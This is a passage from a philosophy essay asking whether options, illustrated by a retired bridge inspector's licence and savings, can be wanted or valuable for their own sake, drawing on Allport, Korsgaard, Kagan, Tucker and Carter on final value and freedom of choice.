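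Mill can accept the second kind of miser if pleasure explains why a person wants something without being the thing he wants. Skorupski (2005), in the Routledge encyclopedia's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)*, reads him this way. Generous people take pleasure in the thought of giving, not in the thought of the enjoyment they will get from it, and Skorupski takes Mill to mean that they want to give as a part of their happiness rather than as a means to it. A miser could take pleasure in the thought of having money in the same way. He would not want the money if the thought of having it didn't please him, but he would not want it for the sake of that pleasure.

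This reading makes sense of the miser, but it makes Mill's conclusion that people desire nothing except happiness less informative than it sounds. If "part of happiness" covers anything that a person finds pleasant to think of and wants for itself, the conclusion means only that people like the idea of whatever they want for itself. Money, power and options can then all be ends in the ordinary sense, and Mill has given no reason to think that pleasure is the real end in each case.

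The order in which a pleasure and a desire arose doesn't determine what a person wants now. This answers a critic who might argue that the desire in Gay's story must be for the pleasure because the pleasure came first. A man may first have sought out a friend because she made him laugh, but it doesn't follow that he still wants her company for the sake of laughing. He may also want to sit with her through an illness, when neither of them is laughing.

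Brenda's desire for the licence was instrumental when she was a young inspector, but that doesn't mean it still is. Her defenders can make the opposite mistake and conclude that the desire is final just because she has stopped inspecting bridges. She may have found another use for the licence, such as getting a discount at the engineering museum.

### The sailor who became a banker

The psychologist Gordon Allport built a theory of personality on the difference between where a motive came from and what keeps it going. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued against Freud and against William McDougall, who traced every adult motive to a few instincts that all people share. In McDougall's system, a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac drew its energy from the parental instinct. Allport replied that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves, which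 he called functional autonomy. Any tie that remains is "historical, not functional", just as a full-grown tree comes from a seed but no longer feeds on it.

One of Allport's examples is a former sailor who craves the sea. He may have come to love it only because he earned his living there, but now he is perhaps a wealthy banker and misses it more than ever. A miser may have learned thrift when he was poor and become more miserly after his poverty ended. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when the building trade rewards it and his standards cost him money. A businessman who has been secure for years ruins his health, and sometimes his finances, to carry on with his plans.

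Allport's sailor and miser are types, not people he had studied, and he fills in their pasts with "may" and "perhaps". His definition also falls short of what Brenda's defenders need. A functionally autonomous motive no longer depends on the purpose it *first* served, but it may still serve another, whereas a final desire serves no further purpose. A woman might join a choir to please her mother and stay after her mother's death because her friends sing in it. Her motive has outlived its original purpose, but she still goes for the sake of something else. The ex-sailor may likewise miss the company, or being young. Allport nevertheless describes such cases as means that have become ends in themselves.

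He lists nine kinds of evidence, several of them weak. The animal studies show behaviour that outlasts its cause. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full, and rats that had learned a long, difficult path kept to it for a time even after learning a short one. Willard Olson put collodion, a syrupy solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears far more than other rats, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. Molluscs that burrow with the tide kept up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides.

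None of this shows that a rat wants to clean its ears for the sake of cleaning them, or that a mollusc wants anything. The effects may not have lasted, either. The rats kept to the long path only "for a time", the molluscs kept up their behaviour for only a few days, and Allport admits that Olson's experiment doesn't show whether the scratching was permanent.

Some of the human evidence has a similar problem. A phobia that begins with one accident can last for life, but it is a fear that nobody wants to have. A man who drank in bouts said his cravings returned every three weeks while he was confined for months without alcohol. Allport grants that such cravings are partly physical, so the man may have wanted a drink for the relief it would bring. When factories withdrew a bonus for faster work, people kept up the faster pace. That may have been habit, as Allport thinks, but they may also have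 suspected that the foreman would notice if they slowed down.

In his argument about instincts, he overlooks the many motives that people acquire but that still serve a further purpose. He says that if curiosity or a mother's devotion is not innate, it must be autonomous. But the desire to carry an umbrella is not innate either, and people who learn to want one still carry it to keep dry.

Allport's observations about students come closer to the evidence he needs. Some take a subject because the college requires it or their parents approve, become absorbed in it, and are unhappy without it for the rest of their lives. It is hard to find a further purpose that all of them share. He also cites studies in which people tended to be interested in what they were good at. These studies can't show that skill turned into interest, since people also practise what already interests them. But almost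 everyone knows someone like the students he describes, and it would be strange to insist that each of them must pursue the subject for the sake of something else.

David McClelland argued in 1942 that functional autonomy might be an extinction phenomenon. Extinction is the gradual fading of a learned response after its reward stops. On this view, Allport had mistaken fading habits for new motives. The rats on the long path fit this suggestion well, but a miser whose greed grows for thirty years does not, because a habit undergoing extinction should weaken.

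The miser is a poor counterexample because his money still rewards him. It makes him feel safe and brings him deference from bank managers, so his case doesn't show whether he would still love money if it brought him nothing. Allport's list includes nobody whose options stay useful while bringing her no security, esteem or other benefit.

### Perfect habits and unfinished pursuits

McDougall had a different objection to the idea that means can turn into motives. If a mechanism could become a drive, he argued, habits and skills should gain more and more driving force as people perfect them. But adults are extremely good at walking, talking and getting dressed, and they usually get dressed in order to go out, seldom for the pleasure of doing it.

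Allport accepted most of this and amended his theory. He now held that skills drive people only while they are still acquiring them. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, and a learner driver is keen to drive until she can do it without thinking. After that, she drives to get somewhere. Allport supported the amendment with experiments in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones and returned to the interrupted ones even against considerable opposition. He thought lasting interests such as science, art and love keep their force because nobody ever finishes them.

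Options look like an ideal case for the amended theory because nobody can ever have all of them. There is always more money to save, another qualification to earn or another language to learn in order to work somewhere else. If unfinished pursuits drive people, someone who began collecting options for an ordinary reason could easily keep going after the reason has gone.

But a pursuit isn't unfinished just because somebody could add to it. Anyone could touch her front door one more time, yet hardly anyone feels that she has left a job unfinished. The people who went back to interrupted tasks were already working towards a result. Similarly, being able to save another pound will bother only someone who already wants more. Allport's amendment could therefore help explain why a desire for options lasts, but not how it became a desire for options.

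The amendment also fits people who accumulate options better than it fits people who keep them. Brenda only renews the licence she already has. She fills in the form each spring and forgets about it, which is more like getting dressed than learning to drive. If Allport is right about perfected habits, she should need some other motive to keep renewing. Some of his own examples also fit the amendment poorly. The ex-sailor may have mastered seamanship decades ago, and the city-dweller who longs for his native hills has no unfinished task there.

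People who can't stop accumulating may also want the progress rather than the options they accumulate. Suppose a stranger gives a lifelong saver more money than she could have saved in a thousand years. Her behavior before the gift would have looked the same whichever she wanted. If she wanted options for their own sake, the gift gives her far more of what she wanted. If she finds that saving has lost its point and takes up another pursuit, she probably wanted the progress, like the chess player who loves a fight.

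Allport restated his views in *Pattern and growth in personality* (1961). According to McGraw Hill's student guide, he held that only some human motives are functionally autonomous, and he distinguished two levels of autonomy. Perseverative autonomy is the tendency of basic behaviours, including addictive ones, to continue without reinforcement. Propriate autonomy belongs to motives connected with the proprium, Allport's term for the parts of a person's life that she regards as most her own.

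The distinction is useful, but neither level establishes that Brenda wants her options for their own sake. If she renews her licence by perseveration, she may have a routine rather than a desire for options. If she renews it because being an inspector is central to who she is, the desire is certainly her own, but it may be a desire to go on being an inspector, of which the licence is a part. She could also want her options for their own sake. Allport's categories don't rule this out, and he was right that we would have to study her present motives to find out.

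Even a complete history of her desire wouldn't show that the desire makes sense. Gay describes people who are so used to resenting injuries that they resent a stone after hurting themselves on it. Association explains their anger but doesn't make it less silly. Association could even give someone a desire for something impossible. For example, a boy who grows up hearing his family praise great geometers may long to square the circle with a ruler and compass.

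The origin of a desire doesn't count against it either, since Gay and Mill think that people come to love virtue much as they come to love money. If the process discredited the miser's desire for money, it would also discredit the honest man's desire for virtue. People can evidently come to want things they once valued only as means, after the original purpose has gone and perhaps without acquiring a new one. Whether the usefulness of those things gives anyone a reason to want them for their own sake is a question about value, which facts about Brenda's past can't answer.

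## The case that usefulness can make a thing valuable for its own sake

Anyone who thinks Brenda has good reason to want her savings for their own sake must say what is good about having money she will never spend. The obvious answer is that money is useful. But on a long-standing view, which Moore shared, a thing's value as an end depends only on its internal features, and usefulness is a relation to something else. Since the 1980s, several philosophers have rejected that view, and some of them think a thing can be valuable as an end because it is useful.

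### Coats and frying pans

Korsgaard distinguished final from intrinsic value in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983). Langton explains in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* that Korsgaard's contrast between ends and means is about how people value things, while her contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic value is about how things come to have value.

Korsgaard's main example is a mink coat. People who want one would not accept a plastic parka instead, even a warmer one. Someone might put a mink coat on a list of things he has always wanted, next to travel and peace of mind, so he doesn't seem to want it only for warmth. Yet nobody would care about coats if people didn't feel the cold. Korsgaard thinks it absurd to call the coat's value unconditional, since it depends on human bodies, on the economy and on what mink symbolises. The same goes for her enamelled frying pans, whose value depends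 on their usefulness.

However, something can be a condition of a thing's value without being what makes it valuable. Fletcher (2009) notes in *Sentimental Value* that usefulness may be only a condition in Korsgaard's examples. A collector may love a pan for its deep blue enamel but lose interest if the base is too warped to fry an egg. Similarly, a host enjoys his party only if nobody gets hurt, but that isn't why he enjoys it.

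The collector finds the pan attractive for its enamel as well as its usefulness. Brenda's savings have no comparable feature, so her defenders need the stronger claim that usefulness can itself make a thing valuable as an end.

### A car that could win

Kagan (1998) argues in *Rethinking intrinsic value* that philosophers should be open to the possibility that a thing's value as an end sometimes depends partly on its instrumental value. His best-known example is Lincoln's pen. He suggests that the world is richer for the pen's existence, and that the pen would probably have no value as an end without its history as an instrument.

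The pen is a poor model for Brenda's savings because its usefulness is in the past. It would be just as precious if it no longer wrote, and one could say that people treasure it only as a relic of a great event, not for its usefulness. Brenda's savings have no history worth commemorating, so if they are good to have, it is because of what they could do now.

Kagan's other examples include a capable racing car and skill in cooking, which are much closer to options. A car parked in a garage can still be capable of winning a race, and a cook still has her skill while she is asleep. If the car and the skill are good as ends partly because of what they make possible, then they are good partly because of a usefulness that nobody is exercising and perhaps nobody ever will.

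A racing car is also handsome and ingenious, so people may value it for those features instead. We can control for those features by comparing it with a second car from the same workshop that is equally handsome and ingenious but has a hidden crankshaft flaw that will stop it from ever finishing a race. Many people would think the first car more worth preserving, even if both were going straight into a museum. This is some evidence that they value the first car's ability to finish a race, and not merely because they want it to race.

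But most useful things inspire no such feeling. Nobody wants to preserve a sack of cement for its own sake because it would make a good path. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) report a similar worry that Michael Zimmerman raised about rare stamps. Nobody thinks a stamp is valuable for its own sake because it helps people communicate, so why should its rarity make it so? They reply that the same question arises about a thing's internal features, and that only a substantive theory of what is good can answer it.

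That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks final value can never rest on a relation. But Brenda's defenders must still explain why her savings are more like the racing car than the cement. The difference is probably excellence, since the car and the cook can each do something difficult very well. Brenda's trained eye for telling a dangerous crack from a harmless one has that sort of excellence, but her savings don't, even though they can pay for almost anything. If Kagan's examples support final value for any of her options, they support it best for those that come from her own abilities.

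### Usefulness as a feature of the thing

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen defend the general claim that a thing can have final value because of its relations. Their examples include a wilderness that humans have never touched, a gun from the battle of Verdun and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They reject the objection that an admirer values the dress only as a means of feeling connected to Diana, answering that someone who idolises her doesn't merely find it useful for some purpose. Similarly, the wilderness would keep its value for people who could never visit it.

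They also distinguish the features for which a thing is valuable from whatever makes those features count. In chess, a move is legal because of the position of the pieces, and the position matters only because people have agreed on the rules. Likewise, human desires may give objects their value, even though people want the objects for internal features such as colour. Brenda's defenders therefore have to show that usefulness is among the features *for which* her savings are valuable. It would not help to show that the savings are valuable only because people have wants.

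Someone who sides with Moore may assign the value to a state of affairs instead of a thing. On this view, the existence of Diana's dress is good, and the dress's history becomes an internal feature of that state. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this gets the order wrong, because the dress's existence is good only if the dress is. The dispute matters less for options, since an option such as Brenda's being able to inspect a bridge on Monday is already a state of affairs.

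Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, argues that only states of affairs can be ends. A person can aim to listen to Lucy or learn from her, but cannot have Lucy herself as a goal. If a state is good only when some outside condition holds, Tucker would assign the value to a wider state that includes the condition. For example, if the friendship between Linus and Sally is good only because it makes them happy, the good thing is their happy friendship. Brenda could accept all this. Her end would be holding a licence that an authority recognises, in a place with bridges to inspect, so the licence's usefulness would be part of what she wants.

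Dorsey (2012), in *Can instrumental value be intrinsic?*, gives a different argument against the older view, denying that instrumental value is always extrinsic. He proposes a dispositional analysis. A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. If a thing's instrumental value consists in a disposition to bring about something good, that value can be intrinsic when the disposition comes from the thing's own make-up. Parsons (2016), in *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, gives the example of a piece of chocolate, which is good because of an internal feature, being made of chocolate, but is good only as a means to pleasure.

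Dorsey concludes that some instrumental value is intrinsic, so philosophers cannot separate ends from means by asking whether a thing's value is intrinsic. His analysis also fits Brenda's savings, which can be disposed to pay for things even if she never spends them. But it doesn't show that usefulness makes anything valuable *as an end*. Parsons says that someone who thought chocolate valuable as an end would be a chocolate fetishist rather than a chocolate lover. Money's usefulness also doesn't come from its own make-up, because a banknote is useful only if people will accept it.

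### Tucker's chain

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker argues that these examples cannot have final value, even on the accounts of final value that his opponents accept. His argument about Lincoln's pen has three steps.

1. If the pen has final value, it has it because it is instrumentally valuable.
2. If the pen is instrumentally valuable, that is because something else has value.
3. So if the pen has final value, it has it because something else has value.

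Tucker calls a thing's value derivative if the thing has it because something else has value. Many philosophers think final value cannot be derivative, because it is where explanations of value end. Health may be good because it leads to happiness, but there may be no further explanation of why happiness is good. If these philosophers are right, the third step rules out final value for the pen. The same reasoning rules it out for the coat, since Korsgaard says the coat's value depends on its keeping out the cold.

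Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that Diana's dress is valuable just because she owned it, not because it was useful. Tucker replies that the dress would not have the same value if Diana had been a villain, so its value depends on the value of her life and actions.

On a second account, a thing lacks final value unless caring about it for its own sake would be fitting. Tucker takes this to mean that the thing merits care, but not because something else does. The pen fails this test too. If it is fitting to care about the pen because of its instrumental value, that is because it is fitting to care about the good it helped to bring about. On a third account, a thing has final value only if it contributes directly to the value of the world. Tucker argues that the pen contributes only because something else does, so its contribution is indirect.

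Tucker's opponents could weaken the test by saying that a thing lacks final value only if it is valuable *entirely* because other things are. Tucker answers that almost everything would then pass. An ordinary kitchen knife's instrumental value depends on the value of what it helps to produce, but also on the shape of the blade and the laws of nature, so the knife would count as having non-derivative value.

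Tucker includes the racing car and culinary skill among the examples his argument excludes, although he doesn't discuss them in detail. The car is useful because it could win races, which makes it valuable only if winning races is worth something. He admits that his argument may not apply to a forest humans have never touched, or to some of Kagan's other examples.

The argument seems to apply easily to Brenda. A follower of Kagan can say that her options are good as an end because they would let her mend the roof or go to Lisbon. Tucker can ask why it is good to be able to do these things. The answer will be that a dry house or a holiday is valuable, so the value of her options is derivative.

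But Brenda's savings, unlike the pen, complicate the second step. Tucker says that a thing has instrumental value because of the value of what it brings about, and unspent savings don't bring about a holiday. If only actual results count, her savings have no instrumental value on which a final value could be based. If possible results count, as they would on a dispositional analysis, the second step has to say that her savings are useful because something else *would* have value if it happened. On the first two accounts, this change creates little difficulty for Tucker, because the explanation still depends on the value of something other than the savings.

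The change causes more trouble on the third account. Tucker quotes Ben Bradley's explanation that a merely instrumental good contributes to the world's value by bringing something else of value into it. A trip to Lisbon that Brenda never takes contributes nothing, so if her unused options make the world any better, they do so in some other way. Tucker can say that they don't make it better, and he may be right, but his argument about the pen doesn't show this.

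### Sentimental value

Tucker also tries to explain why the examples have persuaded so many people. He thinks his opponents assume that anything valuable as more than a mere means must be valuable as an end, although a thing can be valuable in other ways, for instance as a sign of something else. Langton makes a similar point about how people value things. Her character Rudolph values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, not as an end or as an instrument.

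Tucker also objects that his opponents treat "valued" and "valuable" as synonyms. Some people love what others hate, so if valuing a thing as an end made it good as an end, the same thing could be both finally good and finally bad. He suggests that the pen, the dress and the coat instead have sentimental value, which is roughly the capacity to arouse someone's feelings. He does not dismiss this value as unimportant, but a thing has it *for* a particular person, whereas he takes final value to be impartial.

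Fletcher argued that sentimental value is a kind of final value. Fletcher notes that people reasonably refuse to exchange a keepsake for something that would give them a little more pleasure, and may regret parting with it even for a greater good. They also cherish things that belonged to someone who has died, although seeing them hurts. Tucker replies that Fletcher, too, wrongly assumes that all value is value as a means or as an end. The refusal to exchange is also weak evidence, as Tenen's story of Candace and the ring showed. The painful keepsakes are better evidence, because it is harder to say what they are a means to.

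Sentimental value could easily explain Brenda's attachment to her licence, which may remind her of forty years of work. If so, she should be nearly as fond of the card after the authority cancels it. Sentimental value is a much less natural explanation of her attachment to her savings, which she has moved between banks without regret whenever the interest rate improved. Tucker says that sentimental value belongs mainly to particular things, such as an old trophy or a letter from a friend, and there is no particular money that Brenda wants to keep.

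He could extend the idea to savings, since he says the mink coat has sentimental value because of its link to a person's hopes and plans. But almost anything a person cares about has such a link, so even if the savings have sentimental value in this broad sense, we still wouldn't know whether Brenda wants them as an end.

### Three replies to Tucker

Brenda's defenders might first deny that "because" is transitive here. It isn't always transitive. A woman is warm because she lit the stove, and she lit the stove because the house was cold, but she isn't warm because the house was cold. This example concerns causes, however, and Tucker is talking about what makes a thing good. Explanations of that kind seem to be transitive more reliably. If a painting is beautiful because its colours balance, and they balance because of a patch of blue in one corner, then the painting is beautiful partly because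 of that patch.

It is more promising to accept the chain and deny that final value must be non-derivative. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen mention Bengt Brülde's view that a whole can be valuable for its own sake even though its value derives from its parts. Tucker is willing to make an exception for such wholes, but it doesn't cover Brenda's case, because a trip that never happens is not a part of her being able to take it.

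Kindness is a better comparison. It seems to be good partly because other people's welfare matters. If their welfare didn't matter, it would be hard to see what was good about caring for them. Yet many people think kindness is worth having for its own sake, even in someone too ill to help anybody. If the goodness of kindness does depend partly on the value of welfare, Tucker's argument would imply that kindness has no final value either.

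Tucker could accept that result and keep the word "final" for values that need no further explanation. But then his conclusion would bear less on Brenda's question than it seems to. She wants to know whether her options are worth wanting apart from their results, and they could be, even if the value of those results is part of the explanation. This reply shows only that Tucker hasn't ruled out final value for useful options in this looser sense. Her defenders still have to rely on examples such as the racing car for a positive reason to believe in it.

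They could also reject Tucker's first step. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that the coat's final value may rest on the relation that makes it useful, rather than on its instrumental value. A racing car would then be good as an end because it can go very fast, whether or not going fast has any value. But an engineer might marvel at a machine that could very efficiently sour all the fresh milk in a county, and few people would think the world better for having it. What a thing can do seems to count in its favour only if there is some good in doing it, much as the value of Diana's dress seems to depend on her not having been a villain.

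A second reply is to accept Tucker's conclusion but point out that it is about value. Brenda could want her options for their own sake even if they had no final value. Tucker's own complaint about "valued" and "valuable" supports this. Langton says that money has instrumental value and that a miser is "foolish enough" to value it for its own sake. A child may value a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although it has no value at all. Conversely, penicillin was instrumentally valuable for thousands of years before anyone valued it.

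This reply works against all three versions of Tucker's argument. Even the version about fitting attitudes implies only that it would not be *fitting* for Brenda to care about her savings for their own sake. People have many attitudes that don't fit their objects, such as a terror of harmless spiders.

Brenda's position would be more awkward if Tucker's argument convinced her, because she would then want her savings as an end while believing that they were not worth wanting in that way. Some people would call that incoherent, but the conflict would be between her desire and her new belief about value, and she could have had the same desire for years without that belief.

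Dorsey's work does not offer a third reply. The dispositional analysis would not defeat Tucker's argument, because even if usefulness is an internal disposition, someone can ask why it is good to have it, and the answer will mention the value of something else, just as pleasure explains what is good about chocolate. Tucker doesn't discuss this analysis. He says that he will not engage with arguments like Dorsey's, but the paper he sets aside is a different one that Dorsey published in the same year, and it does not rely on examples like the pen.

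### Wanting options because they are useful

On the ground reading, Brenda wants her options for their own sake because they are useful. Tucker's chain doesn't turn this into a desire for what the options would bring about, so it adds no new support for the charge that the desire is self-contradictory. A person can care about a racing car's ability to win, and recognise that this ability matters only because winning does, without wanting the car in order to win.

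It is more doubtful that Brenda has a good reason for her desire. She has none if there is reason to want a thing as an end only when its value doesn't derive from anything else. On a looser view of final value she may have one, though the case is stronger for her trained eye than for her bank balance.

On the ground reading, Brenda wants the option because it is useful, so she should also mind if it stops being useful. Suppose engineers fit every bridge in the country with sensors that detect cracks far better than any inspector could. The authority still renews her licence, and she may still inspect any bridge she likes for a fee, but her inspections would make nobody safer and she has no use for the fee. She should then feel that she has lost most of what she cared about. If she is just as content as before, she probably wanted the choice itself, and she would do better to look for support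 among philosophers who think that freedom has value whatever one is free to do.

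## The case that freedom to choose has value as such

The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks that people have reason to value freedom itself, as well as the freedom to do particular things. He set out this view in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) and returned to it in an interview, Carter and Costella's *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021). The freedom to practise a religion has specific value if practising a religion is worthwhile. Freedom has non-specific value if it is good to have apart from the worth of the particular things one is free to do. If Carter is right, Brenda loses something when her licence lapses, even if no bridge needs inspecting, because she is then free to do one thing fewer.

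### Useful for nobody knows what

Freedom could have non-specific value in three ways. It could be good for its own sake, which writers on freedom usually call intrinsic value and Korsgaard would call final value. It could also be a means to other good things, or a part of them. So Carter can say that freedom is valuable as such without saying that it is an end. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, compares freedom with money, which is surely only a means, although people are glad to have more of it before they have any idea how they will spend it.

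Carter argues that freedom is valuable as a means because people's ends change and they can't be sure what they will want later. If Brenda knew that she would want only a week in Lisbon next March, a ticket would serve her as well as her savings, but she doesn't know, so the savings serve her better. Carter also draws on Mill's argument that societies make progress by leaving people free to try out opinions and ways of life, because nobody knows in advance which will turn out well.

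This helps the ground reading, because it means that Brenda's savings can be useful to her now even though nobody can say what for.

But a person who values her options for this reason values them only as insurance. If Brenda were certain that nobody would ever use any of her options, Carter's argument would give her no reason to keep them. She might still want them for their own sake because they suit so many purposes. Carter would then have described the usefulness that attracts her but not shown that it is a good ground for a final desire.

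Carter also thinks freedom is part of autonomy, the capacity to run one's own life. He cites Lawrence Crocker, who lists things autonomous people do, such as taking risks, holding to a principle and admitting mistakes. Crocker thinks the capacity to do these things is valuable even when the results are negligible or unfortunate. Nobody can hold to a principle unless she could have abandoned it. Since people can hold to principles or take risks in pursuit of any aim, Carter concludes that autonomy requires freedom in general.

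The value of autonomy would give Brenda a reason to keep her licence even if she never used it, but her final desire would then be for autonomy. It is also unclear how much one licence could add to her autonomy. Joseph Raz holds that an autonomous life needs an adequate range of options, and Brenda may already have that, since she has savings, friends and a free week ahead of her.

### Saying no nine times

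The claim that freedom is good for its own sake would more directly support a final desire for options. One piece of Carter's evidence is Isaiah Berlin's description of a prisoner's joy on his sudden release. The prisoner need not have anything particular in mind to do, so Carter infers that he values being free to do things in general. That seems right, but a man leaving prison also expects to want all sorts of things, and he would be just as joyful if he valued freedom only as a means. A better example would be a dying prisoner, too weak to stand, who is glad to hear that the guards have unlocked his door. Such a man is easy to imagine, although he might be glad mainly because somebody had forgiven him.

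Thomas Hurka's argument suits Brenda better, because it applies to people who turn their options down. He thinks that agency, which consists in making a difference to the world, is worth having for its own sake, and that people have more of it when they have more options. On his view, a person with ten options instead of only the best one can "say no nine times" and is responsible for having said it (quoted in Gustafsson 2020, *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*). When a former colleague rings about a job and Brenda declines, she is responsible for staying at home on Monday, whereas the authority would be responsible if her licence had lapsed.

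Gustafsson denies that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. He imagines an employer who tells an employee that she may keep her salary or reduce it to any lower figure, with no pressure to accept less. She can now refuse many salaries, but it is hard to see what is good about that.

He also has an argument for people unmoved by this example. Suppose someone can have a free insurance policy and nothing else. Adding two more free policies that differ from it only in ways no rational person would care about seems to add nothing of value to her freedom. Now suppose we make both additions worse, by charging for one policy and replacing the other with no insurance at all. Making options worse can't make her freedom more valuable. So when she can have insurance free, being able to pay for it or go without it adds nothing of value to her freedom.

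Both arguments concern options that no rational person would take. Brenda's options are different, since a retired inspector might sensibly either accept a few days' work or stay at home. Gustafsson agrees that if freedom had final value, it would have it in cases like hers, where rational people could prefer either option. His examples by themselves show only that some options add nothing. He rejects the final value of freedom even in cases like Brenda's because of a proof that it conflicts with other conditions he thinks such a value would have to meet.

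Friedman (2013), in *Freedom Has No Intrinsic Value*, argues that anyone who makes a deliberate choice treats freedom as a means, because she uses it to pursue the goal of her action. This is true of someone who takes an option to get something. But a pianist who uses her skill to earn a living can also value the skill for its own sake, and Brenda isn't using her licence to get anything.

Hurka's argument still doesn't settle what Brenda wants. If she keeps the licence so that she can turn work down, turning work down is her end. She wants the option itself only if she would be glad to have the choice even if nobody ever offered her work.

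### Whether only particular freedoms matter

Suppose a town council closes the only public library and opens forty new lay-bys. Residents can now stop their cars in forty more places, but most of them would think they had lost out. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka would agree with them, because they think freedom has no value as such. On their view, particular freedoms, such as freedom of speech or conscience, matter because they let people pursue worthwhile projects, or because a state that failed to protect them would not be treating its citizens with equal concern and respect. Carter calls this view the specific-freedom thesis.

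These critics also argue that it is pointless to ask how much freedom someone has overall. If we measure a person's freedom by adding up the value of the things she is free to do, then calling her freer just means that she has more valuable freedoms. Carter agrees about measures of that kind, but he replies that the critics considered no others, and that we could measure how much a person is free to do without asking how worthwhile any of it is.

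This reply answers an argument against Carter's view but gives no one a reason to accept the view. The residents could agree that the lay-bys have increased their freedom by Carter's measure and still not care. To persuade them, he needs his positive arguments, and the best of those treat freedom as a means or as part of autonomy. He can at least agree that the library mattered more, since he thinks specific and non-specific value both count.

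Matthew Kramer agrees with Carter that freedom has value whatever it is freedom to do. Unlike Carter, though, he measures freedom by the physical extent of the actions open to a person with extra weight for the important ones. Carter objects that this mixes up the two kinds of value. In *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017), Kramer also argues that even the freedom to do oneself terrible harm has value, because taking it away from a sane adult for her own protection shows that one doesn't trust her judgement.

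Brenda might well feel this if the authority cancelled her licence because it thought a woman of seventy-eight can't be trusted to know her limits. But she may want the authority's trust more than the option. If she would hardly mind losing the licence when the government abolished all of them, it was probably the insult that upset her.

Pellegrino attacks Carter's view more directly in *The importance of liberty is not in its value*, arguing that the value of the actions people are free to do fully explains why freedom matters. On his view, freedom is a condition for the value of some actions and adds no value of its own. An apology is a plausible example, since it is worth something if the speaker could have kept quiet and very little if he was pressured into it. The freedom to keep quiet makes it possible for the apology to be valuable, but it is not a second good in addition to the apology.

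Pellegrino attributes to Carter the view that freedom has value independently of the actions it allows "or of any other consequence". Carter's argument from ignorance doesn't require such a strong claim. If Brenda's savings are worth having because she may come to want something, their value depends on the value of what she might do with them, though not on any particular use. Pellegrino's account therefore threatens only the claim that freedom is good for its own sake, and not the claim that it is valuable as insurance.

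Pellegrino's view also suggests a different description of Brenda. She is retired, and she may value having retired by choice. If the authority struck her off, she would spend Monday in the same way, but she would no longer be declining to work. On this description, the good thing would be her freely chosen retirement, and the licence would be a condition of it.

Gerald Dworkin's *Is more choice better than less?* (1982) attacks an assumption that teaching notes from Pomona College summarise: an extra option can't hurt a person who doesn't want it, because nobody has to take it, and it will benefit one who does. Dworkin replied that choosing takes time and effort, and that people who have a choice have to take responsibility for it. While Brenda holds a licence, a colleague who is short of staff can ask her to help, which he wouldn't do if she had none, and she may feel guilty when she refuses.

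Dworkin argues that more choice is sometimes worse overall. It can still be worth something in itself, just as a friendship can be worth having for its own sake and still be exhausting. According to the college's *Dworkin on choice Notes for November 14*, he also objected to John Rawls's principle that everyone should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. Most people want less liberty than that, because they want laws against things like pollution. But people who support such laws are usually worried about what their neighbours will do, so their support is weak evidence of whether they value their own freedom for its own sake.

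### A red car or a train

If freedom is valuable as such, it matters what counts as having more of it. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu compared a person who can travel by blue car or red car with one who can travel by blue car or train. Each has two options, but the second person seems to have more freedom of choice.

Garnett (2015) argues in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* that the reasons for valuing freedom as such favour variety. One reason is that people make mistakes about what is worth choosing. Someone who is sure that the blue car is best may be wrong, and an alternative protects her if she is. A train protects her better than a red car, because whatever is wrong with the blue car is probably wrong with the red one too. Garnett also imagines a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers the marriage licence in many fonts. Its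 citizens have many options but hardly any room to live differently from one another or to learn from those who do.

The number of options alone seems to matter very little by comparison. Garnett thinks we would have at most a minimal preference for choosing from a fridge with five hundred identical cans of Coke over one with fifty.

Carter hoped that a measure of physical action would roughly track variety. A second brand of washing powder adds much less to a shopper's freedom than the first did, because she could already wash her clothes. Kramer pointed out that Carter's formula counts combinations of actions, and so counts washing the clothes once with each brand. Carter conceded that the formula was probably at fault.

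Garnett thinks a better formula would not solve the problem. In his example, one restaurant offers fifty different wines and another offers fifty merlots, all at the same price and strength. Drinking any of them has much the same physical effects, yet the first list is far more varied. He suggests imagining that the customers are prisoners choosing a last drink before execution, so that an unusual wine could not lead to anything later.

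Garnett calls the alternative to the blue car "a kind of insurance", so his argument has the same limit as Carter's. It gives Brenda no reason to want different kinds of options if she is certain she will never change her mind.

Garnett argues for variety, but also defends counting. Judgements of variety depend on how we group things. Crocker thought that someone who could be a pitcher or a poet was freer than someone who could be a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. But "pitcher" and "poet" both begin with *p*. We ignore this because we care more about what people do than about spelling, so a judgement of variety already relies on a view about which differences matter. People valued freedom as such partly to avoid relying on views of this kind.

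Garnett largely accepts the reply that these views are usually harmless. People who disagree bitterly about abortion can agree that a choice between contraception and abortion is more varied than a choice between two packets of contraceptives. But he thinks that those who want to prejudge as little as possible should also give some weight to the number of options, because a large number gives some protection against having grouped them badly. A woman who is sure that the colour of a car makes no difference may think otherwise when she has to drive to a funeral. On Garnett's view, how well off a person is in terms of freedom depends on how many options she has, how varied they are and how valuable each one is.

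### Counting without taking sides

Counting options is harder than counting cars. Hillel Steiner proposed measuring a person's freedom as

F / (F + U)

where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents her from doing and U is the number that somebody does prevent. When a driver puts her arm out of the window to signal a turn, she has moved her arm, put it out of the window and signalled. Alvin Goldman would count these as separate actions, and since there may be no end to the ways of describing what she did, there may be no end to the count. Carter follows Donald Davidson, who would say that she did one thing, which we can describe in three ways.

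However, the same movement can have very different results. If Ann can start an avalanche by clapping her hands and Bill can't, Ann seems freer in that respect. Carter therefore weights each action according to how much space and time its foreseeable effects take up.

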